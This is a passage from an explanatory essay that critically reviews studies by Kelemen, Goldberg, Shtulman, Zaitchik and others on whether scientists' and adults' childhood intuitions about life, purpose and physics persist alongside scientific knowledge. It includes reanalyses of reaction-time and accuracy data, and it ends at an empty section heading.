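In both North American samples, time pressure had a larger effect on answers to the question about "any being", even in normal-curve units. Among the Finns, the effect was larger in points but slightly smaller in normal-curve units, so the choice of scale matters there as well. Järnefelt and colleagues excluded many people, mostly from the hurried groups, but the North American results showed the same pattern when they included everyone. *Reasoning about nature's agency and design in the cultural context of China* reports that hurried Chinese adults, most of whom described themselves as atheists, also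 favored the idea that natural things were made intentionally.

These results make it hard to attribute the whole effect to yea-saying or exclusions. But they concern a creator rather than a purpose, and a person can think trees produce oxygen for animals without thinking anyone made the trees.

### What the objections mean for the scientists

Neither study by Roberts and colleagues included professional scientists. Even with unlimited time, the participants accepted nearly 40% of the teleological statements, compared with 15% for the scientists tested by Kelemen and colleagues. The choice of scale therefore matters less for the scientists, because their acceptance rate without time pressure was closer to the error rate on the controls.

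The scientists' rise from 15% to 29% on the teleological statements is a shift of 0.48 in normal-curve units. Their errors on the controls rose by 3 points. If they went from 5% to 8%, consistent with the 7% average for all participants in that research, the shift is only 0.24. It could be larger on the false controls alone: if those accounted for the entire increase, errors on them would have risen by about 5 points, and going from 5% to 10% is a shift of 0.36. The controls would match the teleological statements only if the scientists had started with about 3% of the false controls wrong, or if a bias toward answering "true" had improved their scores on the true controls and so hidden a larger rise in errors on the false ones.

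The objection about scale is therefore weaker for the scientists' result than for the students'. Yea-saying and exclusions are harder to rule out, because Kelemen and colleagues left out so many people. Reanalyzing the scientists' individual answers, with everyone included and the false controls kept separate, would be a more direct test than another study of students.

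## Biology professors deciding what is alive

Kelemen's physical scientists judged many explanations from outside their own fields, and every test explanation was false. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) avoided both problems with an experiment on biology professors. In *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, they asked undergraduates, and then professors, to decide quickly whether things are alive.

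According to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*, participants saw a long list of words, one quickly after another. The words named animals, plants, still artifacts such as brooms, moving artifacts such as trucks, still natural things such as boulders, and moving natural things such as rivers. The professors worked at Yale and Johns Hopkins and had taught college biology for about 25 years on average.

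The students were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals. Among nonliving things, they had more trouble with natural things than with artifacts, and with moving things than with still ones. The professors showed the same pattern. They had significantly less difficulty with plants than the students did, but they still had some. They had no detectable advantage over the students on nonliving things.

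Earlier experiments with undergraduates indicate roughly how large these differences are. In *Does Adult Category Verification Reflect Child-like Concepts?*, Goldberg (2001) tested about 30 University of Pittsburgh students in each of three experiments. The students judged as quickly and accurately as they could whether words named living things. They saw each of about 160 words three times.

| Harder words | Easier words | Extra time | Loss of accuracy |
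|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (tulip, elm) | Animals (robin, tiger) | Over 50 milliseconds | Almost 10 points |
| Moving things (cloud, car) | Still things (bed, coat) | About 20 milliseconds | Over 4 points |
| Moving natural things (ocean, blizzard) | Still artifacts (napkin, desk) | About 50 milliseconds | Over 12 points |

The 50-millisecond lag is only about a fifth of the one Shtulman and Valcarcel found for astronomy statements, but people read and judge a single word much faster than a sentence. The drops in accuracy are large for such an easy question.

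A bias toward answering "yes" is much less of a concern here than in the experiments on teleology. The right answer is "yes" for both tulips and tigers, and "no" for both oceans and napkins, so a general preference for one key would affect both sides of each comparison. A bias toward "yes" would also make plants easier to classify, but people found them harder than animals.

### How much practice biologists have

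Whether plants are alive is one of the most basic questions in biology, and the answer doesn't depend on how one reads "in order to". A biologist who has taught for decades must have learned it fully. If biological training replaced the childhood idea of life, professors should be able to confirm that an elm is alive as easily as they confirm that a tiger is.

Shtulman and Young's point about string theorists still applies to some biology professors. A cell biologist who works on yeast may go for years without wondering whether tulips are alive, and even a botanist seldom has to ask, because nobody disputes the answer. But biologists have just as little professional reason to ask whether tigers are alive, and the professors found animals easier to judge than plants. Lack of practice explains the result only if people get more practice with animals outside work. They may, since people often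 have reason to check whether a fish or an insect is still alive.

Practice would also explain why the professors improved on plants but apparently not on rivers. Biologists spend a lot of time thinking about plants as organisms and almost none thinking about why rivers aren't. But this is a problem for the idea of replacement, because someone who defines life by things like metabolism and reproduction has the same reason to judge that a river isn't alive as that a broom isn't, and shouldn't need separate practice with each.

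Age makes the comparison with students harder to interpret. After 25 years of teaching, the professors were probably at least 30 years older than the undergraduates, and people generally respond more slowly with age. If a professor took 50% longer on every word, a 50-millisecond lag would grow to 75 milliseconds without any increase in conflict. Age could therefore hide part of the benefit of expertise, for plants as well as nonliving things. A comparison with English professors of the same age, like the one Kelemen and colleagues made, would help.

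### Other reasons to hesitate over a tulip

In everyday English, "alive" tends to suggest animals. *Naming Practices and the Acquisition of Key Biological Concepts* reports that children aged four to nine have trouble working out what the word covers, and that English speakers have more trouble than Indonesian speakers. One reason may be that the English word "animal" sometimes includes people and sometimes excludes them, which makes related words harder to learn. Someone who hesitates over whether a tulip is alive may therefore be unsure what "alive" covers in the question.

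Goldberg asked about "living things" rather than what is "alive", and the undergraduates still had trouble with plants. Ambiguous wording also does little to explain their other mistakes. Undergraduates who took the question to be about animals should have rejected clouds and cars easily, and any who took it to be about anything active would have been using the childhood meaning that the experiment was designed to detect.

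Students may also have been slower on plants because they were less familiar with them. Goldberg matched the lists for average word frequency, length and number of syllables, so the students weren't slower simply because the plant words were rarer or longer. But this matching doesn't guarantee that they knew the things themselves equally well. Many people who have often read the word "elm" couldn't pick one out in a park, while nearly everyone can recognize a tiger. Biologists presumably know more about plants than students do, so this explanation also predicts that professors will have less trouble with them.

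*Attention "Blinks" Differently for Plants and Animals* suggests that people may take in pictures of plants less fully than pictures of animals. That can't directly explain these results, because the participants read words.

Typicality is a harder explanation to dismiss. People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, though few of them believed as children that penguins aren't birds. Plants may likewise be less typical examples of living things than animals are. Zaitchik and Solomon (2008), in *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer’s disease*, asked 40 healthy adults to name some living things. Nearly all named animals, but only 75% named a plant. Matching words for frequency and length doesn't control for this difference in typicality.

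Typicality can explain the trouble with nonliving things too. *Ignored in sight, out of mind* describes research in which people place plants between the clearly animate and the clearly inanimate, along with cars and wind. If people judge whether something is alive partly by how much it resembles a typical animal, they will take longer to classify anything in between, whether or not it is alive.

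Results for motionless natural things provide some evidence for this account. Rissman and Liu (2025) report in *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid* that people are slower and less accurate on natural things such as caves and oceans than on artifacts such as slippers and bicycles. A childhood belief that moving things are alive would not explain the difficulty with caves, which don't move. But caves resemble animals at least in being natural, and Goldberg had predicted that people would find it harder to reject things that more closely resemble living things.

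Rissman and Liu also tested 169 Americans twice, and those who had the most trouble classifying plants as alive the first time generally had the most trouble the second time (a correlation of 0.87). How much trouble people had also predicted their attitudes, such as whether they thought humans have a right to extract natural resources. So the effect is more than noise from hurried key presses, and it may depend partly on how people regard nature as adults.

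The typicality and coexistence explanations are partly compatible, because childhood ideas may have determined which living things seem typical. Goldberg suggests that associations learned early in childhood, such as the one between life and movement, remain part of how adults categorize living things. If so, 25 years of teaching biology do not entirely remove them. But an association that briefly slows a professor is much less than a surviving theory that plants are not alive, and the experiment better supports the association.

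### Childhood answers without a deadline

Some patients with Alzheimer's disease make the same mistakes even without time pressure. Zaitchik and Solomon interviewed 24 patients (average age 81), 20 healthy older people (average age 74) and 20 young adults (average age 20). The researchers read out the names of four animals, two plants, six natural phenomena and eight artifacts, and asked about each, "Is a(n) x alive, is it a living thing?"

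| Group | Called no nonliving thing alive | Called some natural phenomena alive, but no artifacts | Called some of both alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Healthy older people | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Alzheimer's patients | 29% | 21% | 50% |

The patients' answers were systematic. All of them said that all four animals were alive, and their mistakes were mostly about active things. 63% called fire alive, 46% the sun and 33% an airplane, compared with 21% for a mountain and 4% for a table. Mistakes were more common in patients with more severe dementia. In the published breakdown by severity, 9 of the 24 patients called artifacts alive, compared with 12 in the figures above, but in both, 17 patients called something nonliving alive.

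This scoring left out the flower and the tree, so the evidence about plants comes from another part of the interview. When asked to name living things, only 25% of the patients mentioned a plant, compared with 75% of the healthy older people.

The ambiguity of "alive" may have contributed here, even though the question also used "living thing". A third of the patients included dead people, animals or plants when asked to name things that are not living things, as if the question were partly about what had died. Zaitchik and Solomon doubt that these patients simply misunderstood, because most of them also listed ordinary objects.

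Lombrozo and Zaitchik (2006), in *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease*, studied when people explain things by their purpose. They asked 17 Alzheimer's patients, 12 healthy people of the same age and 12 young adults ten questions, each with two possible answers. For "why is the sun so bright?", the choices were "so that animals and plants have enough light to survive" and "because the chemical reactions on the sun produce light". Purpose was a reasonable answer to the four questions about things like cars and eyes, but not to the six about things like trees and mountains.

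Patients chose explanations based on purpose more often than the other groups did, and the difference was largest where those explanations were unwarranted. In *Inferring design*, Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik (2007) conclude from a fuller set of results that patients systematically prefer such explanations. That set includes the 2006 results, so the two publications don't independently confirm the preference. Religion doesn't seem to be the reason for it, since patients were not similarly ready to credit a divine designer, according to *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*.

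Guessing is a more serious concern. Someone who picks at random between two answers will choose the purpose half the time, which would look like a strong belief in purpose compared with healthy adults, who rarely choose it. Lombrozo and Zaitchik reply that the patients chose the purpose more often than chance when it was warranted, so they weren't guessing throughout. But a patient could know what eyes are for and still guess about mountains, and the 2006 report allows that the patients may have been ambivalent about the unwarranted explanations. The purposes may also have been easier to understand, since animals needing light probably makes more sense to someone with dementia than chemical reactions on the sun.

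### Lost knowledge or lost suppression

These patients might have lost the scientific knowledge that used to rule out the childhood answer, or they might still have that knowledge but no longer be able to suppress the childhood answer. Only the second possibility would be direct evidence that healthy adults suppress it.

Zaitchik and Solomon favor the explanation that patients lose biological knowledge. When asked what it means to be alive, 78% of the mildly impaired patients mentioned biological properties, such as eating or growing, compared with 20% of the more impaired patients. Similar shares of the two groups mentioned movement or activity (56% and 53%). The patients' biological knowledge seems to have faded as the disease progressed, while their sense that activity matters did not. Lombrozo and Zaitchik similarly propose that people explain things by their purpose when they have forgotten,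 or can't retrieve, the real causes.

The healthy older people fit this explanation less well. Eighteen of the 20 mentioned a biological property, yet six called some natural phenomenon alive. At least four must have done both, so they knew something about what living things do and still gave the childhood answer. They may have been unable to suppress that answer, or they may have thought that the biological description fits, since a fire consumes fuel, grows and eventually dies. Some may also never have learned much biology, since people in their seventies at the time of the study had gone to school around the 1930s and 1940s.

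Harvard Magazine's *Is executive function foundational for conceptual learning, Harvard profs ask* (2015), an account of later research by Zaitchik and the psychologist Susan Carey, attributes such mistakes to inhibition that has become too weak to suppress the instinct that moving objects are alive. Inhibition is part of executive function, the mental abilities people use to control their attention and behavior. Carey and Zaitchik found that young children with better executive function scored higher on biology tests. In training sessions run by their colleague Igor Bascandziev, such children also learned more about how body parts work together and gained a better understanding of what "alive" and "dead" mean, which the sessions hadn't explicitly covered.

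This shows that executive function helps children learn biology. It is weaker evidence that adults need executive function to suppress an old idea, because children with better control of their attention are likely to learn more of any subject. A direct test would measure inhibition and biological knowledge separately in patients with dementia and see which better predicts whether they call the sun alive. Dementia often damages both, so the test would need patients in whom one had declined much more than the other.

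Even if the patients had lost their knowledge of biology, the childhood theory could have coexisted with that knowledge all along. But Zaitchik and Solomon's account makes it easier to believe that the patients formed the idea afresh. They argue that people are born with a lifelong tendency to see anything that moves by itself as an agent, meaning something that acts toward goals. The professors hadn't forgotten their biology, but they could have the same tendency, and it might be enough to make them hesitate when deciding whether a river is alive.

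## Professors judging statements from ten fields of science

Goldberg and Thompson-Schill tested biologists on a single distinction and compared them only with much younger people. Shtulman and Harrington gave science professors statements about 50 concepts and compared their answers with those of humanities professors and other adults of roughly the same age. Shtulman and Valcarcel had already used the statements with 150 students in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), after their smaller study of 65 students in 2011.

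### Four statements for each concept

The 200 statements cover ten fields: astronomy, evolution, fractions, genetics, germs, matter, mechanics, physiology, thermodynamics and waves. Each field has five concepts, and each concept has four statements with the same predicate. For example, the subjects paired with "is composed of matter" are rocks, numbers, fire and air.

| | Scientifically true | Scientifically false |
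|---|---|---|
| Intuitively true | Rocks | Fire |
| Intuitively false | Air | Numbers |

Children tend to decide what is material by touch, so they think fire is material, because they can feel its heat, and air is not. The statements about fire and air are therefore counterintuitive, and those about rocks and numbers are intuitive.

Half the statements of each kind are true and half are false, so a tendency to answer "true" can't be mistaken for an intuitive belief the way it could be in Kelemen's experiment. Someone who pressed "true" every time would get half the intuitive statements and half the counterintuitive ones right, and would show no accuracy gap.

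Balancing true and false statements matters for timing too, because Shtulman and Harrington's participants took an average of 4.17 seconds over false statements and 3.88 over true ones. If every counterintuitive statement had been false and every intuitive one true, this difference alone would have made participants almost 0.3 seconds slower on the counterintuitive ones. The design lets readers compare true statements with each other (air is matter, rocks are matter) and do the same for statements that are false according to the answer key (fire is matter, numbers are matter). Participants took longer over the counterintuitive statements in both comparisons, by 0.55 seconds when the statements were true and 0.40 when they were false.

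The four statements share a predicate, but they aren't always equally clear. A candle flame consists largely of hot gas and glowing soot, so a chemist has good reason to call fire matter, but the answer key marks that as a mistake. It also marks "being cold can make a person sick" as false, though a doctor might think of hypothermia. Some intuitive statements are flawed too. For example, the key marks "sound travels through foam" as false, even though foam only muffles sound. But if such problems are more common among the counterintuitive statements, they could slow down experts especially, because experts know the exceptions.

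### What the students did

The 150 students attended Occidental College, where Shtulman teaches, and had typically taken three or more college courses in math and science. According to Occidental College, they were slower and less accurate on the counterintuitive statements in all ten fields. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* reports an average lag of almost half a second. Shtulman reports that the conflict appeared for 43 of the 50 concepts (86%) and in nearly every student.

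The result for each concept depends on just four statements. For the concept of life, the intuitive ones are "fish are alive" and "rocks are alive", and the counterintuitive ones are "coral is alive" and "the sun is alive". Students might hesitate over coral simply because they seldom think about it. If such incidental differences between statements were the only cause of hesitation, they should slow people on the intuitive statements about as often as on the counterintuitive ones, and only about 25 of the 50 concepts would seem to show a conflict.

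A consistent bias in the choice of examples is harder to rule out. An experimenter usually needs an unusual example to write a true statement that sounds false, such as "cold pennies are denser than hot pennies". People may be slow to judge unusual examples whether or not they ever had a mistaken theory about them. The same problem arises with tulips, which are less typical living things than tigers.

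### Science professors and other older adults

Shtulman and Harrington tested 104 students, with an average age of 19.6, and 48 adults aged 50 to 87. Of the older adults, 21 were Occidental College professors and 27 came from the local community, including accountants, writers and therapists. Everyone judged the statements as quickly as possible, without a fixed deadline.

| Older adults | Number | Average age | College math and science courses | Accuracy gap | Lag |
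|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science professors | 10 | 64.7 | 15.9 | 9 points | 0.46 seconds |
| Humanities professors | 11 | 58.7 | 4.2 | 13 points | 0.82 seconds |
| Non-professors | 27 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 20 points | 0.72 seconds |

The science professors were more accurate than the other two groups on both kinds of statement, so knowledge of science clearly helped on this task. That is a useful check, because Kelemen's scientists had rejected unwarranted explanations no more often than humanities scholars did.

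It's less clear that scientific training narrowed the accuracy gap. The gap differed significantly among the three groups, but most of that difference was between professors and non-professors. The published averages and test statistic imply that individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 7 points. With that much variation and so few professors, the 4-point difference between the science and humanities professors has a 95% confidence interval from about −2.5 to 10.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The humanities professors had taken barely more science than the non-professors, yet their gap was 7 points smaller. Something other than scientific training seems to help academics here, as it may have in Kelemen's study.

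### Whether the scientists' lag was really the same

Shtulman and Harrington describe the lag as "comparable" across the three groups and conclude that scientists are no more immune to the conflict than anyone else. They base this on a nonsignificant test of whether the lag depended on occupation (F(2,45) = 1.57, p ≈ 0.22). But with only ten scientists, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and the scientists' average lag was the shortest.

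The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large a difference the test could have missed. An F value of 1.57 for the three average lags implies that individual lags had a standard deviation of about 0.49 seconds. The 38 other older adults had an average lag of 0.75 seconds, 0.29 seconds longer than the scientists'. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.64 seconds, so the scientists' lag could be anything from slightly longer than the other adults' to more than four-fifths shorter. A difference would have had to be about half a second, or two-thirds of the other adults' lag, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

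The same calculation puts the scientists' lag between about 0.15 and 0.77 seconds. So they very probably had a lag, which is evidence against the simplest form of replacement. But the figures don't show that decades of science left the lag unchanged.

The students' lag was 0.36 seconds, shorter than the scientists' lag of about 0.46 seconds, but older people are slower at almost everything. On the intuitive statements, the older adults took 27% longer than the students. Lengthening the students' lag by 27% makes it about equal to the scientists'. By this measure, long careers in science gave the scientists no advantage over students who had taken an average of 3.6 college math and science courses. The scientists were probably faster than the average older adult, though, so this adjustment may overcorrect for their age.

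Shtulman and Lombrozo say that the science professors judged counterintuitive statements more accurately than undergraduates but no faster. The professors were about 45 years older, so the comparison of speed means little without an adjustment for age. If they were as fast as the students, their expertise may have made up for some of the slowing that comes with age.

The scientists were also judging statements mostly from outside their own subjects. They came from biology, chemistry, geology, kinesiology, psychology and physics. A physicist might be an expert in mechanics, waves and thermodynamics, but not in germs or genetics, and a psychologist would be an expert in few of the ten fields, if any. Shtulman writes that the professors were slower on counterintuitive statements in several fields, "including their own". But Shtulman and Harrington don't report the professors' lags for each field,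 and splitting ten people by specialty would leave only one or two in each group.

### From germs to fractions

The lag varied greatly among fields. Shtulman and Harrington give these averages for the students and for all the older adults, including the professors.

| Field | Students' lag (seconds) | Older adults' lag (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Germs | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Mechanics | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Astronomy | 0.18 | 0.29 |
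| Matter | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Evolution | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Genetics | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Waves | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Physiology | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Thermodynamics | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Fractions | 0.84 | 2.11 |

The short lag in mechanics does not show that students have got rid of their naive physics. In the 2011 study, Shtulman and Valcarcel found that students were right on 78% of the intuitive mechanics statements but only 50% of the counterintuitive ones, which is chance level. Someone who has never learned the science has no scientific answer to conflict with the intuitive one, and many of the correct responses may have been guesses. The lag is a good measure of conflict only where people mostly know the right answer.

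Fractions have a different problem. People can judge the intuitive statement "12/13 is greater than 1/13" by comparing 12 with 1, but in the counterintuitive statement "1/13 is greater than 1/30", the larger denominator makes the smaller fraction. Two extra seconds is a long time to suppress an intuition, so it seems more likely that many older adults were working out the answer.

Fractions also account for more than a third of the difference in lag between the older adults and the students. Without fractions, the average lag was 0.31 seconds for the students and 0.54 for the older adults. General slowing would explain a lag of about 0.40 for the older adults, so a small age difference remains. Shtulman and Harrington conclude that the conflict doesn't diminish with age. The figures support this, except possibly in genetics, but there is much less support for the idea that the conflict grows.

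### Whether people have just learned these facts less well

People may take longer to judge a counterintuitive fact because they have learned it less thoroughly. Most people easily learn that rocks are matter, but learning that air is matter takes more effort. Weaker learning could produce both the slower responses and the lower accuracy, even if the childhood theory had disappeared completely.

Shtulman and Valcarcel's main evidence against this explanation is that the most accurate of their 150 students had the largest lags (overall accuracy ranged from 59% to 89%). As Scientific American points out, better learning should make people faster, so the explanation predicts the opposite. But if the intuitive and scientific answers compete, students who have learned the science well may face more conflict, because they have a strong scientific answer as well as the intuitive one.

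This is a clever argument, but the same result could arise in at least two other ways. One is that careful students take longer over difficult statements and get more of them right. The other is that the lag was measured only on correct answers. Suppose two students each need 3.4 seconds to judge that air is matter and 5 seconds to judge that cold pennies are denser than hot ones. If the weaker student gets only the first right and the stronger student gets both, their average times for correct answers are 3.4 and 4.2 seconds. The stronger student then seems to experience more conflict, even though both took the same time over each statement. Comparing students only on statements that they all got right would avoid this second problem.

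The professors don't continue the trend either. They had the shortest lag of the three older groups, but should have had the longest if greater mastery meant more conflict. Conflict may increase while people are learning the science and decrease once they know it very well. That could reconcile the two results, but ten professors are too few to establish it.

Shtulman's other reply is that professional scientists also show a lag. But a geologist judging statements about genes may not have learned the relevant facts any better than an undergraduate.

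If weak learning causes the lag, the lag should be longest in fields where people learn the science late. In 2011, Shtulman and Valcarcel classified fractions, germs, inheritance, matter and physiology as fields in which ideas usually change in the first ten years of life, and the other five as fields in which they change later, if at all. They report an average lag of 0.51 seconds in the late fields and 0.38 in the early ones, as the weak-learning explanation predicts. But their field-by-field figures for the late fields average only 0.30 seconds. In Shtulman and Harrington's data, the students' lag was also slightly shorter in the late fields (0.32 seconds against 0.41), and the two lags were nearly equal when fractions were left out. Students seem to hesitate just as much over ideas they met early. This is only modest evidence against the weak-learning explanation, because many people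 learn fractions early but never learn them well.

Confidence ratings could provide a better test of whether weak learning causes the lag. The 65 students in 2011 rated how certain they were after every answer, and their most common rating was 100%. Shtulman and Valcarcel included the ratings mainly to give people a short rest and didn't analyze them. If the lag remained among answers people were completely sure of, weak learning would be a less plausible cause. Changing how well people know the material would be an even more direct test, and Shtulman and Young later used the task to study the effects of instruction.

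None of these tests shows whether the competing intuition is a whole theory or just an association, for example between matter and solid things.

### The same design in mathematics

Mathematics offers a way to reduce the influence of everyday experience, since nobody sees the sum of two fractions the way they see rocks. Stricker, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *Interference between naïve and scientific theories occurs in mathematics*, gave 62 university students 196 statements about fractions, algebra, units and geometry, probability and basic concepts. They kept the four-way design, as in these statements about adding fractions:

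| | Mathematically true | Mathematically false |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitively true | 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/4 | 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7 |
| Intuitively false | 1/10 + 1/10 = 1/5 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/4 |

The false statement about 2/7 is tempting because it comes from adding the top numbers and then the bottom ones. Students were less accurate on the counterintuitive statements in all five areas and slower in all but probability. The probability statements were much longer, which may have hidden a lag.

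Stricker and colleagues conclude that the conflict doesn't depend on perceptual experience. This is open to doubt, because the counterintuitive sums in their examples also require more arithmetic. A person checking that 1/10 + 1/10 = 1/5 must add the fractions and then simplify 2/10, whereas checking that 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/4 only requires adding. Some of the lag may be the time the extra step takes, as with the older adults and their fractions.

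The researchers also gave the students a 15-minute mathematics test. Those who scored higher had a much smaller accuracy gap (a standardized coefficient of −0.69). Together with a test of quick arithmetic and the students' school grades, the scores explained about half of the variation in the gap. But the test and the gap overlap as measures, because someone who is good at mathematics gets more of the counterintuitive statements right, which narrows the gap almost by definition. The result is therefore not strong evidence that learning protects people from intuitive errors.

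The lag, however, had no reliable relationship with any of the three measures of achievement (the coefficient for the mathematics test was −0.12). Better students were therefore not clearly faster or slower at resolving the conflict, whereas the most accurate of Shtulman and Valcarcel's students had longer lags. Similarly, among the professors, the scientists were clearly more accurate, but it is uncertain whether they had shorter lags.

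We would expect that combination if training taught people to give the right answer while leaving the old one in place. But it could also arise because the lag is a poor measure of differences between people. The lag is the difference between two average response times, so it includes the random error in both. Stricker and colleagues found that students with a large lag or accuracy gap in one area of mathematics didn't necessarily have one in another, with no correlation above 0.33. A measure this inconsistent would correlate only weakly with achievement even if learning did shorten the lag. With 62 students, the true correlation between the lag and the test score could plausibly be as strong as −0.36.

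They also tested whether people who are better at suppressing misleading responses have less trouble with counterintuitive statements. Students saw a picture with a word and decided whether the two matched. Rejecting "cat" beside a picture of a dog is harder than rejecting it beside a cup, because cats and dogs are related. Students who coped better with the related words had a slightly smaller accuracy gap, but the correlation (−0.25) wasn't significant, and there was almost no correlation with the lag. These results don't support the idea that a general ability to suppress responses determines how well people handle these conflicts, but they don't rule it out either, since the study had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30.

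## Physicists judging naive ideas in a brain scanner

Shtulman and Harrington's ten science professors judged statements from ten fields, so each was an expert on only part of the test. In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) gave 25 physicists statements about physics. Of these experiments, theirs most closely matched the test to what the experts knew. They also scanned the physicists' brains for signs of suppressing naive ideas.

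Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of activity in each part of the brain. Studies of misconceptions have concentrated on three areas near the front: the lower and middle parts of the frontal lobes, and the anterior cingulate, which lies deeper, between the two halves of the brain. All three tend to become more active when people hold back an automatic response, as in the Stroop task.

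### Falling balls and electric circuits

In an early study, Dunbar, Fugelsang and Stein (2007) showed students films of a large and a small ball falling, either at the same speed or with the large one falling faster. Dunbar reports in *The Biology Of Physics* that the anterior cingulate became more active in physics students when the large ball fell faster, and in other students when the balls fell at the same speed. Each group seems to have reacted to the films it thought were wrong. Dunbar also suggests that students who use a scientific idea correctly may be inhibiting an older idea.

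The films give little support to that suggestion. The students who hadn't studied physics presumably had no well-learned scientific theory to conflict with their intuition, yet they showed the same kind of activity when a film contradicted what they expected. If the physics students still expected heavy things to fall faster, the film of balls falling together should have caused some conflict in them too. Their reaction was the reverse of the other students', as expected if the scientific theory had replaced their intuition. A small remaining conflict could still have gone unnoticed.

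Masson and colleagues (2014), in *Differences in brain activation between novices and experts in science*, used diagrams of electric circuits. Many people think a single wire from a battery will light a bulb, but the current needs a complete loop. The experts were undergraduates who had taken at least five college physics courses, and the novices were arts and humanities students who had taken no physics in high school or college. According to *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research*, all three frontal areas were more active in the experts when they judged circuits that showed the misconception. Brault Foisy and colleagues (2015), in *Is inhibition involved in overcoming a common physics misconception in mechanics?*, again used falling balls. They found that the lower and middle frontal areas were more active in physics students than in humanities students, but the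 anterior cingulate was not.

A basic weakness of these comparisons is that the groups differed in almost everything relevant. Dumontheil, Brookman-Byrne and colleagues (2022) report in *Neural and Cognitive Underpinnings of Counterintuitive Science and Maths Reasoning in Adolescence* that in both studies the physics students were right at least 93% of the time and the humanities students at most 4%. Physics students may think harder about a circuit simply because they know more about circuits. In Masson's study, they were also slightly more accurate on circuits that showed the misconception (99%) than on correct ones (93%), so their accuracy showed no sign that the misconception interfered.

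Another problem is that a scan divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and some will pass an ordinary significance test by luck. Versteeg, Hafkemeijer and colleagues (2020), in *An Understanding of (Mis)Understanders*, point out that most studies comparing people who understand a concept with people who don't, including the three above, found no significant difference in these areas after correcting for these chance results.

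### Physicists on their own subject

Allaire-Duquette and colleagues tested physicists aged 28 to 60, all with PhDs and most of them university professors. Each judged 64 statements about physics and 64 about biology. The physics statements covered mechanics and thermodynamics, including gravity, matter and heat, and the biology statements covered topics such as natural selection and photosynthesis.

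The researchers paired each counterintuitive statement with an intuitive one about the same concept. For example, people who think that only hot things contain thermal energy will rightly accept "a campfire contains thermal energy" but wrongly reject "an ice cube contains thermal energy". Every physicist has studied thermal energy, whereas a string theorist may never think about moss. However, a campfire is a more typical example of something with thermal energy than an ice cube is, so this pair has the same weakness as tigers and tulips.

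The physicists had up to ten seconds to judge each statement and were told to be both fast and accurate. They usually answered in about four seconds, so the time limit itself put little pressure on them.

| Statements | Correct: intuitive | Correct: counterintuitive | Accuracy gap | Time: intuitive | Time: counterintuitive | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 96.3% | 80.6% | 15.7 points | 3.54 seconds | 4.18 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
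| Biology | 89.6% | 76.4% | 13.2 points | 3.18 seconds | 3.46 seconds | 0.27 seconds |

The physicists' lag on counterintuitive physics statements has a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.76 seconds. The evidence that experts hesitate over counterintuitive statements in their own field is much better here than in the earlier studies. The physicists also got about six of the 32 counterintuitive physics statements wrong, compared with about one of the 32 intuitive ones.

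Six mistakes is a lot for people with a doctorate in the subject and several seconds to spare. Professional physicists and biologists helped check the statements, but some may still have been ambiguous. If most of the physicists' mistakes were on the same few statements, errors in the answer key would be a more likely explanation than a childhood theory, but the published averages don't show whether this was the case. The average times may also include wrong answers, which would make the lag harder to interpret.

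In *Coexistence of Misconceptions and Scientific Conceptions in Chemistry Professors* (2020), Potvin, Malenfant-Robichaud and colleagues scanned the brains of 17 university and pre-university professors, who had taught for 14 years on average, while they judged statements about chemistry. The professors were right on 96% of the intuitive statements and 71% of the counterintuitive ones. The researchers compared response times only for pairs in which a professor had judged both statements correctly. Professors took an average of 3.06 seconds on the intuitive statements and 3.63 seconds on the counterintuitive ones, a lag of 0.57 seconds. Each professor's two averages came from the same pairs, so the lag couldn't come from leaving out different topics on each side, as it could in Shtulman and Valcarcel's study.

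Some of the chemistry statements may have tested vocabulary more than intuition. One was "The strength of an acid depends on its concentration", which is false because chemists use "strength" to mean how readily an acid gives up hydrogen ions. In everyday speech, "strong" can mean concentrated, as in a strong drink, so a professor who pauses over the statement may be checking which meaning applies.

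### Why the lag was longer in physics

The physicists' lag on counterintuitive statements was more than twice as long in physics as in biology. Their errors rose about fivefold from intuitive to counterintuitive statements in physics and slightly more than doubled in biology. If weak learning caused these effects, the physicists should have had less trouble in physics. The results fit better with Shtulman and Valcarcel's suggestion that people who know the science well face more conflict.

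But the researchers hadn't matched the physics and biology statements for length, and the physicists took longer on the physics statements even when these were intuitive. The physics statements may have required more working out. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that expertise led the physicists to reason more about physics, but they call the comparison speculative. Giving biologists the same 128 statements would help test this explanation. If they also had a longer lag in physics, the statements would be responsible rather than the physicists' training.

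The study also had no group of non-physicists, so it can't show whether a physics career shortens the lag. Potvin and Cyr (2017), in *Toward a durable prevalence of scientific conceptions*, compared a much wider range of people, from preschoolers to science teachers, on a task about floating and sinking. A common mistake is to think that bigger or heavier objects are more likely to sink. The science teachers were faster and more accurate than the preschoolers, elementary students and secondary students.

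Allaire-Duquette and colleagues take this as a sign that naive ideas become less dominant with age and expertise. The teachers' accuracy supports that, but their speed is weaker evidence, because adults respond faster than small children on almost any task. A fairer comparison is the extra time each group took on misleading objects as a share of its total time. Even a smaller share for the teachers could mean either that the naive idea had weakened or that they had become quicker at suppressing it.

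### What the scans showed

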